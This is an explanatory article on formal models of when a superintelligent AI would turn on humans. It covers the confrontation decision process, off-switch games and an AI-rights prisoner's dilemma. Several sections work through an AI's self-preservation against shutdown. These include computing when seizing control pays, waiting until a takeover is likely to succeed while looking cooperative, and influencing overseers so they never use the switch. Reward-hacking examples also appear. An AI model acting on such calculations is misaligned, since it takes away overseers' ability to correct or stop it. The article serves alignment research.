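# Hostility models: formal accounts of how a superintelligent AI could turn on humans, and what they assume about its motives

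## What a hostility model is, and what it can mean for an AI to be hostile

A hostility model is a formal model that states the conditions under which an AI's conduct towards humans would switch from peaceful to harmful. The AI is usually one that does not yet exist, either an AGI, with broadly human-level ability across most intellectual work, or a superintelligence, far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. Different models borrow from decision theory, the game theory of war, or the equations that biologists use for competing species. The models are meant to show when such an AI would turn on people, and what people could change beforehand.

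### The parts of a model

A model of conflict has to specify the parties. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use two players, "humans" and "AIs", although there are billions of humans and there may one day be several AGIs. They took this simplification from models of war that treat a whole nation as one player. They add that it may be accurate for the AIs, because millions of copies that had the same goals and could coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. Some other models have one AI that decides alone, with humans as part of its surroundings. Others have two populations whose growth rates depend on each other.

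A modeller must then state what each party wants and what it can do. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each player wants to pursue its own goals and can either "attack" or "ignore" the other. Humans attack the AI if they shut it down, retrain it or take total control of it, and the AI attacks humans if it does anything that could stop them from pursuing their goals. A player that ignores the other just pursues its own projects. "Attack" therefore covers both the use of military force and a company's decision to replace a faulty program with a better one.

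The last part of a hostility model is the onset, the condition or moment at which the AI begins to act against humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) defines it explicitly. The onset comes when the AI expects more value from seizing control than from staying under human control. Salib and Goldstein's model has no such moment, because attacking is the better move from the start and remains so as long as the ranking of the payoffs doesn't change.

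Some formal treatments of AI catastrophe lack these parts. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams the routes by which a self-improving AI could seize control from humanity, covering both how humans build the AI and features of the AI itself. The diagram helps analysts estimate risk by showing which events would have to occur. A hostility model also accounts for how the AI decides whether to fight, based on what it stands to gain or lose.

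### The weight on human welfare

A single piece of notation makes it possible to compare motives across models. Let the AI's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, be

U = G + w × H

where G measures how well the AI's own goal is going, H measures human welfare, and w is the weight on human welfare. If w is below zero, the AI wants humans to be worse off for its own sake, and this is spite. If w equals zero, human welfare counts for nothing, and this is indifference. If w is above zero, the AI cares about humans to some degree. The weight covers only what the AI wants for its own sake. An AI with w = 0 might still keep its users healthy because healthy users pay for its computers, but that benefit already sits inside G.

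Suppose an attack changes G by g and lowers human welfare by L. The AI's utility then changes by g − wL, so the AI gains from the attack whenever g is greater than wL. The table shows this change for two invented attacks that each lower human welfare by 20. One advances the AI's own goal by 10, and the other sets it back by 5.

| w | Motive | Attack that gains the AI 10 | Attack that costs the AI 5 |
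|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Spite | +30 | +15 |
| 0 | Indifference | +10 | −5 |
| 0.25 | Weak care | +5 | −10 |
| 1 | Strong care | −10 | −25 |

The indifferent AI attacks whenever it would gain from attacking and otherwise leaves people alone. Only the spiteful AI will accept a loss to do harm. An AI that cares only weakly about people may still attack them. At w = 0.25, it carries out the first attack because a quarter of the human loss is smaller than its own gain.

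Saklakov models two agents, one at each end of the non-negative range of w. The misaligned agent's reward has no penalty for harming or disempowering humans, which corresponds to w = 0. The aligned agent loses so much utility by harming humans that it never gains from confrontation, which corresponds to a very large positive w. "Misaligned" here means that an AI's goals differ from those its developers or humanity would want, and does not imply ill will.

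Researchers have long used this notation to study human behaviour. In 1994 the economist John Ledyard proposed a utility function equal to a person's own payoff plus a weight times everyone else's. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) lists this function and gives the sign of the weight the same meaning: positive for altruistic people, zero for people who maximise their own money, and negative for spiteful people. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) applies such a weight to two-player games and, unlike most earlier work on the subject, allows it to be negative.

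Researchers can also estimate the weight from people's choices. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a third of choosers put negative weight on the other person's payoff, although concern for others was the norm and concern for oneself was much stronger. A negative weight in an experiment does not amount to a wish to do great harm. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI systems, says that a general and unconditional preference for doing great harm to others is rare in humans.

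The Center defines spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences "at least under some conditions". The notation doesn't capture such conditions well, because a vengeful agent may be harmless until someone wrongs it, and its w would then change sign. An agent that punishes only to discourage future wrongs is not spiteful, since the punishment serves its other goals. The size of w, unlike its sign, also depends on the units used to measure G and H, and nobody has a common unit for, say, paperclips and human welfare.

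*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system trained with a reward may not maximise that reward, or anything else, when people use it. A formula for U describes an idealised agent, and experiments are needed to show whether it fits a real system.

### Motive and conduct

The weight w describes a motive, whereas "hostile" in ordinary speech covers both motive and conduct. An AI could act in a hostile way without a hostile motive. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers on the debate about superintelligence, illustrates such indifference with the way humans treat other species. Builders destroy an anthill to make way for a motorway. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to.

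Eden places all three under indifference, which seems right about their motives, but their conduct differs. The road builders do nothing about the ants, while a trapper studies where the mink goes, hides his traps and adjusts his methods when the animal learns to avoid them. One can tell the two apart by imagining the victims gone. The builders would lay the same road across empty ground, but the trapper would have no reason to set a trap.

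The destruction of the anthill is side-effect harm, which is done in pursuit of a goal without any act directed against the victim. An AI that ruined the climate by running its factories, with no plan concerning people, would do this kind of harm. Instrumental hostility is acting against humans because they are an obstacle, a threat or a source of resources, with no wish to harm them. It requires no emotion, but it does require a plan that takes humans into account. It can include everything a human enemy might do, such as deception, sabotage and surprise. Three situations can give an indifferent AI a reason to act this way.

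The simplest form of hostility is competition for resources. A gardener throws a net over her cherry tree because birds want the same cherries she does, not because she dislikes birds. Humans and an AI might compete in this way for energy, land or computing power. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company regards computing time that a misaligned AI spends on its own goal as waste, just as the AI regards human projects as a waste of resources it could use.

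In the second situation the AI defends itself against a threat, as a family does when it calls an exterminator after wasps nesting above the porch have stung a child. For an AI the threat would be shutdown or reprogramming, because an AI that humans have switched off cannot pursue its goal. Agents with very different goals would share this reason to keep running, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formulation, a decision criterion favours continued operation only if continuing has a higher expected value than accepting the interruption. It may not, for instance, when the task is complete or another system will take it over. Even an AI that has an incentive to resist will do so only if it has the means and acts on the incentive.

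Pre-emption means striking first because you expect the other side to strike. For example, suppose a separating couple share a bank account. Neither wants to ruin the other, but each fears finding the account empty, so one of them withdraws everything first. Unlike defence, which responds to an existing danger, pre-emption responds to a forecast of what the other side will do, and that forecast may rest only on what the other side is expected to forecast about you. Humans can also strike first. In Saklakov's analysis, a policymaker who foresees that an AI would gain from a takeover shuts it down beforehand. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's first strike would be drastic, because an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much wider group of people. An AI that attacks at all therefore has reason to disable its opponents permanently.

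### Games, equilibria and the value of the future

In pre-emption, each side tries to anticipate the other, and game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are both better off if both stay silent than if both confess, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as the players in this game. The matrix below shows the payoffs they assign, divided by a thousand, with the AI's payoff first in each cell.

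| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the AI's dominant strategy. The same is true for humans, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack, which leaves each side with 1 when each could have had 3 by ignoring each other.

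These payoffs measure how well each side does by its own goals, so both players are indifferent to each other. Subtracting the human payoff from the AI's in every cell makes the AI spiteful, with w = −1. It then gets 0 for mutual attack, 5 for attacking alone, −5 if humans alone attack, and 0 for peace. Attack still dominates and the equilibrium is the same, so an observer who saw only the war could not tell whether the AI was indifferent or spiteful.

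The difference appears when peace becomes more valuable. Suppose mutual peace is worth 6 to each side instead of 3, perhaps because the two trade. The indifferent AI now gets 6 by leaving peaceful humans alone and only 5 by attacking them. Mutual peace has become an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, because a player that expects an attack still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by not fighting. Game theorists call this an assurance game, where the only reason to attack is fear of being attacked. The spiteful AI still attacks, because it values peace at 6 − 6 = 0 and an unprovoked attack at 5.

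A matrix leaves out time, which matters a great deal to an AI deciding whether to accept losses from a conflict now for the sake of freedom later. Models of such decisions use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t today, so a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. An AI with a high γ therefore loses much more than one with a low γ if humans switch it off, and has more to gain by preventing that. An increase in γ can start a conflict even if w stays the same.

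### The objection, and why the motive matters

Many writers on AI risk regard talk of hostility as a mistake. Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a malevolent machine and locate the danger in indifference. Sienicki and Sienicki consider "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question because it makes the danger appear to depend on a machine developing human-like hostility. Applied to formal models, the objection is that a modeller who makes humans the opponent and gives the AI a move called "attack" has assumed malice before the analysis begins. We can test this by checking what value of w each model's equations require.

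Identifying the motive matters because each one calls for a different remedy. To prevent harm as a side effect, developers would have to give the AI a goal, or limits on its actions, that take account of people. Threats and treaties are of little use when the AI has no plan concerning humans. If the motive is competition for resources, Salib and Goldstein propose making peace worthwhile by giving AIs rights to hold property, make contracts and bring basic tort claims. If the motive is the threat of shutdown, a legal right not to be switched off would be a more direct remedy, but they doubt that it would work alone, since humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it. Preventing a pre-emptive attack requires some way for each side to convince the other that it will not strike first.

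Developers would have to deal with spite earlier, during training. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests judging agents on how well they do rather than on whether they beat other agents, and removing examples of pointless retaliation from the data an AI learns to imitate. It is not confident that these measures would work on an AI that turns out to be misaligned in other ways.

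## An AI that may be switched off decides whether to seize control

The simplest hostility model has a single AI with one decision to make. In a January 2026 preprint, Saklakov describes an AI that humans may switch off and asks when it would do better to seize control. He calls this the confrontation question and represents it as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states in discrete steps and collects rewards.

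### Cooperate or confront

The AI earns a reward r for every step it runs. While humans are in control, they have a probability p at each step of shutting it down for good, after which it earns nothing. The AI can also "confront" them, which can mean anything from disabling the off-switch to using force. Confrontation always succeeds in this model, but the AI loses a one-time amount C and misses one step's reward while it takes over. From then on it earns r at every step and nobody can stop it.

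Suppose first that the AI cooperates. The chance that it is still running after t steps is (1−p)^t, and it multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. The value of cooperating is therefore

V_coop = r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1−p))

The threat of shutdown makes the AI give less weight to future reward, as if it were more impatient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, the AI would value its future at 100r. If the chance of shutdown at each step is p = 0.01, the AI in effect discounts each step by a factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the value drops to 50.25r.

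If the AI confronts humans at once, it gets

V_conf = −C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

which is 99r − C when γ = 0.99. Saklakov defines the confrontation incentive, Δ, as V_conf − V_coop, and the AI attacks if Δ is positive. It has no reason to attack later rather than now, because its situation never changes while it is running. If an attack is worthwhile at all, waiting only adds risk.

Setting Δ to zero gives the highest cost at which the AI would still fight:

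C* = r × [γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))]

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this critical cost is 99r − 50.25r = 48.75r. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate a 1% risk.

The AI's decision also depends on its patience, γ. If confrontation has no cost, the AI attacks when γ is above 1/(1+√p), which is about 0.91 for p = 0.01. A positive cost raises this threshold, but any finite cost leaves it below 1, so a sufficiently patient AI always attacks if p is above zero. The table gives the six cases that Saklakov works out, with C and Δ in multiples of r.

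| γ | p | C | Δ | Does the AI attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | +47.75 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | −1.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | +0.74 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | −1.26 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.33 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 | No |

The AI in the last row has a 50% chance of being switched off at every step. It could end that risk by seizing control, and the only penalty would be missing one reward. It still cooperates, because it cares so little about the future that this one reward matters more than the later ones it would secure. Saklakov labels this case roughly neutral, although by seizing control the AI would lose a quarter of what it expects from cooperating.

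He concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove the off-switch, based on theorems by Turner and colleagues about what most reward functions favour in certain environments. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which four of the six cases are peaceful and the incentive disappears once C exceeds C*.

### Where the hostility comes from

A small rearrangement of the formula shows what makes the AI attack:

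Δ = [r/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p))] − (C + r)

The part in square brackets is the value the AI loses because of the threat of shutdown, which is the value of an undisturbed future minus the value of a threatened one. The part in round brackets is what the AI gives up by taking over, including the missed step. In the worked case, the AI loses 100r − 50.25r = 49.75r to the threat, so it attacks if C + r is less than 49.75r.

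If p = 0, the term in square brackets is zero and Δ = −C − r. The AI then loses by attacking even if the attack is free and certain to succeed, so it never attacks people who do not threaten it. The next table shows how large the threat must be before an AI with γ = 0.99 turns on humans.

| Cost of takeover | Onset when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% per step |
| r | 0.021% per step |
| 10r | 0.125% per step |
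| 48.75r | 1% per step |
| 90r | 10.2% per step |
| 98r or more | never |

If an AI would give up little by seizing control, even a very small risk of being switched off is enough reason to do it. But there must be some risk. Saklakov's definition of the "misalignment regime" requires both that the AI be indifferent to humans and that humans have some propensity to shut it down, so it excludes an AI with the same goal that nobody would ever switch off.

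Humans affect this indifferent AI's decision only through p, and it would respond in the same way to a faulty power supply that it could replace. A spiteful AI would also count human losses as a gain, so it would attack even harmless people (p = 0) if that gain exceeded C + r. The case p = 0 therefore distinguishes the two motives, and the AI in this model behaves like an indifferent one that defends itself.

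In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reaches a similar result without fixing a reward or a discount factor. If a goal takes time to achieve, people who might cancel it lower its expected attainment, and the more ready they are to step in, the more they lower it. The result holds only if the agent considers its goal settled and expects no benefit from being corrected. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects its overseers to catch its mistakes may be better off with them in place.

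*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems to the same effect from innocuous-looking conditions on an agent's preferences. Agents that meet these conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even at some cost. An agent will try to get itself switched off if it expects to do worse by running. Clark notes that in these theorems the cost an agent will bear grows with its patience, just as C* grows with γ.

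Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that Thornley's agent cares about where its actions lead, not whether it tampered with the button to get there. This condition is more doubtful than the others, and an agent that objected to tampering itself would violate it. Thorstad also argues that an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and that self-preservation could help one goal while damaging another. In the notation used here, such an AI has w above zero. Saklakov rules out such an AI by assumption, so his thresholds describe what an indifferent AI would do, not how likely developers are to build one.

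### Takeovers that fail and takeovers that pay

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds is easy to relax. Let q be the chance of AI victory, and suppose that humans destroy the AI if it loses. The value of confronting them becomes −C + qγr/(1−γ), and the AI attacks if

q > (1−γ)(C + V_coop) / (γr)

With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = r, the right-hand side is (1 + 50.25)/99, or about 0.52, so this AI needs a slightly better than even chance of success. If p is 0.001, it needs a chance of 0.93, because it has more to lose. If p is 0.1, a chance of just over 0.10 is enough. Humans who threaten a weak AI more often without switching it off therefore make it more willing to try a desperate attack.

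The possibility of failure also gives the AI a reason to wait. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that if the AI's prospects improve with time, its options are no longer limited to attacking now or never. Suppose the AI in the worked case has a 60% chance of winning today and will have a 90% chance in ten steps. An attack today is worth −1 + 0.6 × 99 = 58.4 in units of r. Cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 81.2, after allowing for the chance that humans switch the AI off in the meantime. Never attacking is worth 50.25. The AI therefore waits, and for those ten steps nobody can tell from its behavior that it differs from an AI that will never attack.

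The assumption that the AI earns the same reward before and after a takeover matters more. Control over the world would presumably bring it energy and computers that humans now use for themselves. Let b be the extra reward per step that these resources bring, and return to a takeover that always succeeds. If nobody threatens the AI, so that p = 0, its incentive becomes

Δ = γb/(1−γ) − (C + r)

With γ = 0.99 and C = r, this is positive if b exceeds about 0.02r, so a gain of about 2% per step is enough for the AI to attack people who would never have switched it off. If its chance of winning is only 90%, the gain has to exceed about 13%, and at even odds the takeover must more than double its reward. The AI is as indifferent as before, but it now attacks because it competes with humans for resources, so it still has a reason to fight even without the threat of shutdown.

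The gain could also be negative, because an AI that relies on human engineers, factories and power stations might receive less reward after a takeover than before it. With p = 0.01 and C = r, the AI in the worked case stays peaceful if it expects the loss of human help to cut its reward by more than about 48%. The danger from an indifferent AI therefore depends heavily on b, for which the original model has no symbol.

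### Humans as the second player

Saklakov first treats humans as a fixed hazard, then as a player who either trusts the AI and lets it run or pre-empts by shutting it down. The AI either cooperates or fights. He describes most of the payoffs only in words. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Humans pre-empt | Humans trust |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights** | low, low | V_conf, very low |
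| **AI cooperates** | 0, moderate | high, high |

The "high" payoff for the AI is V_coop, so Δ measures what it would gain by betraying humans who trust it. Under Saklakov's theorem, trust and cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if Δ is negative, but if Δ is zero or more, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists, and humans pre-empt while the AI fights.

The second half is right that peace is not an equilibrium when Δ is above zero, because an AI that humans trust then gains by fighting. It is wrong when Δ is exactly zero. The AI then gets the same payoff from fighting as from cooperating, and humans who face a cooperating AI do better by trusting it than by shutting it down. Neither side gains by changing only its own choice, so peace is a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov argues that humans would not rely on an AI with nothing to lose by betrayal. That is a good reason to call such a peace fragile,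 but it is still an equilibrium. An exact tie would hardly ever occur, so the mistake matters little.

The violent outcome, in which humans pre-empt and the AI fights, may not be an equilibrium. Humans who expect the AI to fight do better by pre-empting, since "low" beats "very low". But if humans pre-empt, a cooperating AI gets 0 and a fighting AI gets "low", which may be above or below 0. Saklakov writes in his proof that the AI "gets shut down either way". If fighting cannot save the AI and lowers its payoff by C, then fighting is worth −C. For any positive C, the AI then does better by not resisting, so the pair of choices he names as the equilibrium is not one.

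No pair of fixed choices would be an equilibrium in that version of the game when Δ is positive. If humans trust the AI, it is tempted to fight. If it is going to fight, humans would rather shut it down first, which makes resistance pointless. But if the AI is not going to resist, humans would rather keep it. The standard solution is for each player to choose at random, with probabilities that make the other's options equally good. Here humans would trust the AI with probability C/(C + Δ), which is about 2% in the worked case with C = r. The AI would fight just often enough to make trusting it and shutting it down equally good for humans. If misplaced trust harms humans nine times as much as a needless shutdown, the AI would fight one time in ten. Humans would therefore shut down many AIs that were not going to resist.

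Saklakov's equilibrium is easy to restore by assuming that an AI that fights has some chance of surviving pre-emption. With γ = 0.99 and C = r, a chance slightly above 1% makes fighting worth more than 0. Mutual attack is then an equilibrium even if Δ is negative, because an AI that expects an attack has nothing to lose by resisting. A negative Δ therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

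The theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. Saklakov doubts that humans could know the sign of Δ for a real system, because computing what an advanced AI would gain from each course of action may be intractable. Humans would then have to guess, and with the same nine-to-one stakes, they would pre-empt whenever they thought the AI was more than 10% likely to fight. Some of the AIs they shut down would have had no reason to attack.

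### Does trust remove the threat?

The pessimistic half of the theorem depends most on what "trust" means. Humans who trust the AI let it run and do not intervene. Yet when humans trust the AI and it cooperates, its payoff is V_coop, which includes a probability p that they shut it down at each step.

If trust instead means that humans will not switch the AI off, then p = 0 whenever they choose trust. Cooperation is worth r/(1−γ) to the AI, and it would lose C + r by fighting. Peace is then an equilibrium for any cost of zero or more, however far-sighted the AI is. Saklakov writes that the incentive Δ might rise if the AI foresaw an attack, but he keeps it fixed and doesn't consider that it would fall if the AI foresaw trust.

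Treating p as fixed is partly reasonable, because companies replace old models and run out of money, and governments change. A promise not to shut down an AI out of fear would leave these risks in place. If a takeover would set the AI back only a little (γ = 0.99 and C = r), their combined risk must be below about one in 4,850 per step for peace to hold.

Humans would also have to make the AI believe them, which is the same difficulty Salib and Goldstein saw in a legal right not to be switched off. If the AI's power is growing, it would likewise struggle to make humans believe its promises. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws on the theory of war to argue that a side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. Humans might therefore keep the switch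 even if giving it up would remove the AI's present reason to attack.

An AI could also reduce its risk of shutdown on its own. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies to Saklakov and argues that p, C and r would all change over time. In his scenario, the AI cooperates with humans while it builds factories, power plants and computers in space. At first it depends on parts from Earth, so it would lose a lot in a war. As its own industry grows, humans lose the ability to switch it off, and p falls towards zero without a war.

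Potapov makes this argument in words, but Saklakov's formulas can be used to estimate its strength. Suppose that p stays at 0.01 for 20 steps and then drops to zero. With γ = 0.99, the value of cooperating rises from 50.25r to about 83.5r, and the critical cost falls from 48.75r to about 15.5r. The prospect of independence gives the AI less reason to attack, but it would still attack if a takeover cost less than this. Potapov's argument therefore also depends on his claim that an early war would be costly.

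Whether peace lasts after the AI becomes independent depends on b. If Earth has nothing more to offer it, then b = 0, and an unthreatened AI has no reason to attack. Potapov thinks that the resources of space would bring b close to 0. But an independent AI would also have less to fear from a war, so C would fall along with p. At C = 0 and γ = 0.99, it would attack for a gain of just over 1% per step. He also recognises that people may not wait passively as they lose control, since they may be unable to commit to cooperation and the AI may be unable to show that it would not exploit them.

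Clark lists two ways an AI could avoid being switched off without moving into space. It could make itself indispensable, or it could influence the people who hold the switch. Either could lower p without violence. Humans would keep the formal power to shut the AI down but would never use it. Under Saklakov's criterion, this counts as peaceful coexistence, because he includes no separate outcome for humans losing control without noticing.

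An AI that cares about people might do this too. Clark argues that a goal defined by human welfare rules out destroying humanity but doesn't by itself rule out manipulating a few overseers. Saklakov's aligned agent avoids this only because he penalizes it for seizing power as well as for harming people.

### An AI that learns from being switched off

In Saklakov's model, shutdown gives the AI no information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead assume that a person who reaches for the switch may know something the machine does not.

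A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act without asking, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know what U is.

Suppose that the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is not negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

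min{ E[U | U>0] × Pr(U>0), E[−U | U<0] × Pr(U<0) }

where E stands for an expected value and Pr for a probability. The first term is what the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm that it would risk by acting without asking. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never a mistake. If the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

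*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A digital assistant has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It assigns equal probability to every value between −40 and 60 that the booking could have for her, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, with an average benefit of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which gives 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

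People make mistakes, so the more general result allows for them. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and let π′(U) be the slope of that curve, or how much more readily she allows better actions. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then waiting is strictly best when

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(correction)

A correction is when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The right-hand side is what the robot would expect to lose if these corrections were random. The left-hand side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how much the human's decision depends on whether the action is good.

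If the human's decision doesn't depend on U, the slope is zero and so is the left-hand side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which strikes good and bad plans alike, and the robot never strictly prefers to wait for that human's decision. The fixed p in Saklakov's model is a hazard of this kind. Every shutdown is a pure loss for his AI because, in his model, shutdown is unrelated to how good the AI's actions are.

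The AIs in the two models also have different motives. The robot in the off-switch game has no goal of its own, only a positive weight on human welfare. An indifferent AI can use Alice's opinion only if it contains information relevant to the AI's own goal. So the game gives developers a reason to build AIs that care what people want and are unsure what that is, but it doesn't show that an AI that is already indifferent would accept shutdown.

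Care without uncertainty is not enough either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car with a toddler on board. Giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows the way to the preschool and the child's decision to stop it would be little evidence of how well it was driving. A very confident AI might come to view any human's decision to switch it off the same way.

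Even a small chance of human error can be enough to make the assistant act without asking. In Neth's second example, the assistant considers all values between −10 and 90 equally likely for the booking. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, perhaps because she is deceiving herself, the assistant does better by not asking. In the first example, where the assistant was less sure, the limit is about 31%. But developers cannot simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

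An AI may still avoid being switched off by a perfectly rational human if it knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has found some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The two versions are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of code. If the code runs, the human and the assistant both receive the same payoff, as follows.

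| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse if she has version 1.0, where the wrong code would crash her computer, and to agree if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about the newer code and running the older code without asking, since the older code can cause at most a small loss. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

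Garber and colleagues show that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything it knows. If the human lacks some of that knowledge, giving them more information can make the AI defer less often under the best policy. In the file example, the assistant bypasses the off-switch half the time, solely for the human's benefit.

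## Humans and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other

Saklakov first worked out what an AI would do alone, then gave humans a choice. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the *Virginia Law Review* published in final form in 2026, Salib and Goldstein let both humans and AIs choose from the start whether to attack or ignore the other. They use this game to argue that giving AIs contract, property and tort rights would make humans safer.

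### Which AIs the game covers

The game applies to AIs with conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and moderate power. Salib and Goldstein write that the danger does not require AIs "to be evil, or to hate humans", and that goals can conflict because of ordinary faults in training. Developers reward a system for certain behaviour, and it may learn a goal that was merely correlated with the reward. An AI steering a boat in a video game earned points for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons, instead of finishing the race. Another AI learned to gather apples and to pick up shields against monsters, but kept collecting shields in a world that had no monsters. Goals could also conflict without such faults if two hostile groups of people each built an AI that served only its own side.

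Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will decide and planning around it. An AI without this ability might be easy to switch off because it would not predict the attempt.

"Moderate power" covers the range between an AI that humans can reliably control regardless of its goals and one that could defeat humans with almost no losses or risk. An AI in this range could win or lose a war with humans, so changing the law can affect whether it fights. Salib and Goldstein think the range is wide enough to include some superintelligent systems.

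### What makes attack the better move

Under current law, the company that built an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. The company gets all the benefit of replacing a misaligned AI but bears only part of the risk. Police, courts and perhaps soldiers would side with the company against an AI that resisted, so they would become targets too.

The payoffs are the ones in the earlier matrix, now at full size, with the AI's first in each cell.

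| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Salib and Goldstein derive the ranking from four assumptions. The winner gains resources that the loser would have used. Fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. Attacking is better than defending against an attack. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Peace therefore leaves 6000 units of value in the world, a one-sided attack 5000 and a two-sided war 2000.

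These payoffs give the AI two reasons to attack. If humans leave it alone, it gains 5000 − 3000 = 2000 by attacking, which we can call temptation. If humans attack, it gains 1000 − 0 = 1000 by attacking too, which we can call fear. Both gains are also positive for humans, so attacking is the dominant strategy for each side.

War is the default in this game only because of how Salib and Goldstein ranked the payoffs. If a one-sided attack brought only 2900, neither side would be tempted to attack a peaceful opponent, and the game would be an assurance game. If each side lost 500 in a two-sided war, fear would no longer be a reason to attack, and the game would be chicken. Neither side would fight an opponent that was sure to attack, but each would still want to strike one that was sure to give way. Salib and Goldstein mention both alternatives, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because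 it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

An AI does not have to be malicious to attack. Suppose the human payoff measures human welfare, and the AI gives it a weight w relative to its own payoff. Attacking peaceful humans raises the AI's payoff by 2000 and lowers theirs by 3000, so the AI prefers to attack if w is below 2/3. Fighting back against humans who attack raises its payoff by 1000 and lowers theirs by 4000, so it prefers to fight back only if w is below 1/4. Attack is therefore the dominant strategy for any AI with w below 1/4, including one that cares slightly about people. An AI with w between 1/4 and 2/3 would attack people who left it alone but would not fight back against people who attacked it.

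### Penalties, protections and promises

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with a punishment such as a fine would not help, because an AI that expects humans to switch it off already stands to lose everything.

A legal right not to be deleted or retrained would at least give the AI something to lose. In a model of such a right, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, while the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

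| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. The AI then gets a payoff of 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys and there is no war. But this peace lasts only as long as humans exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking them.

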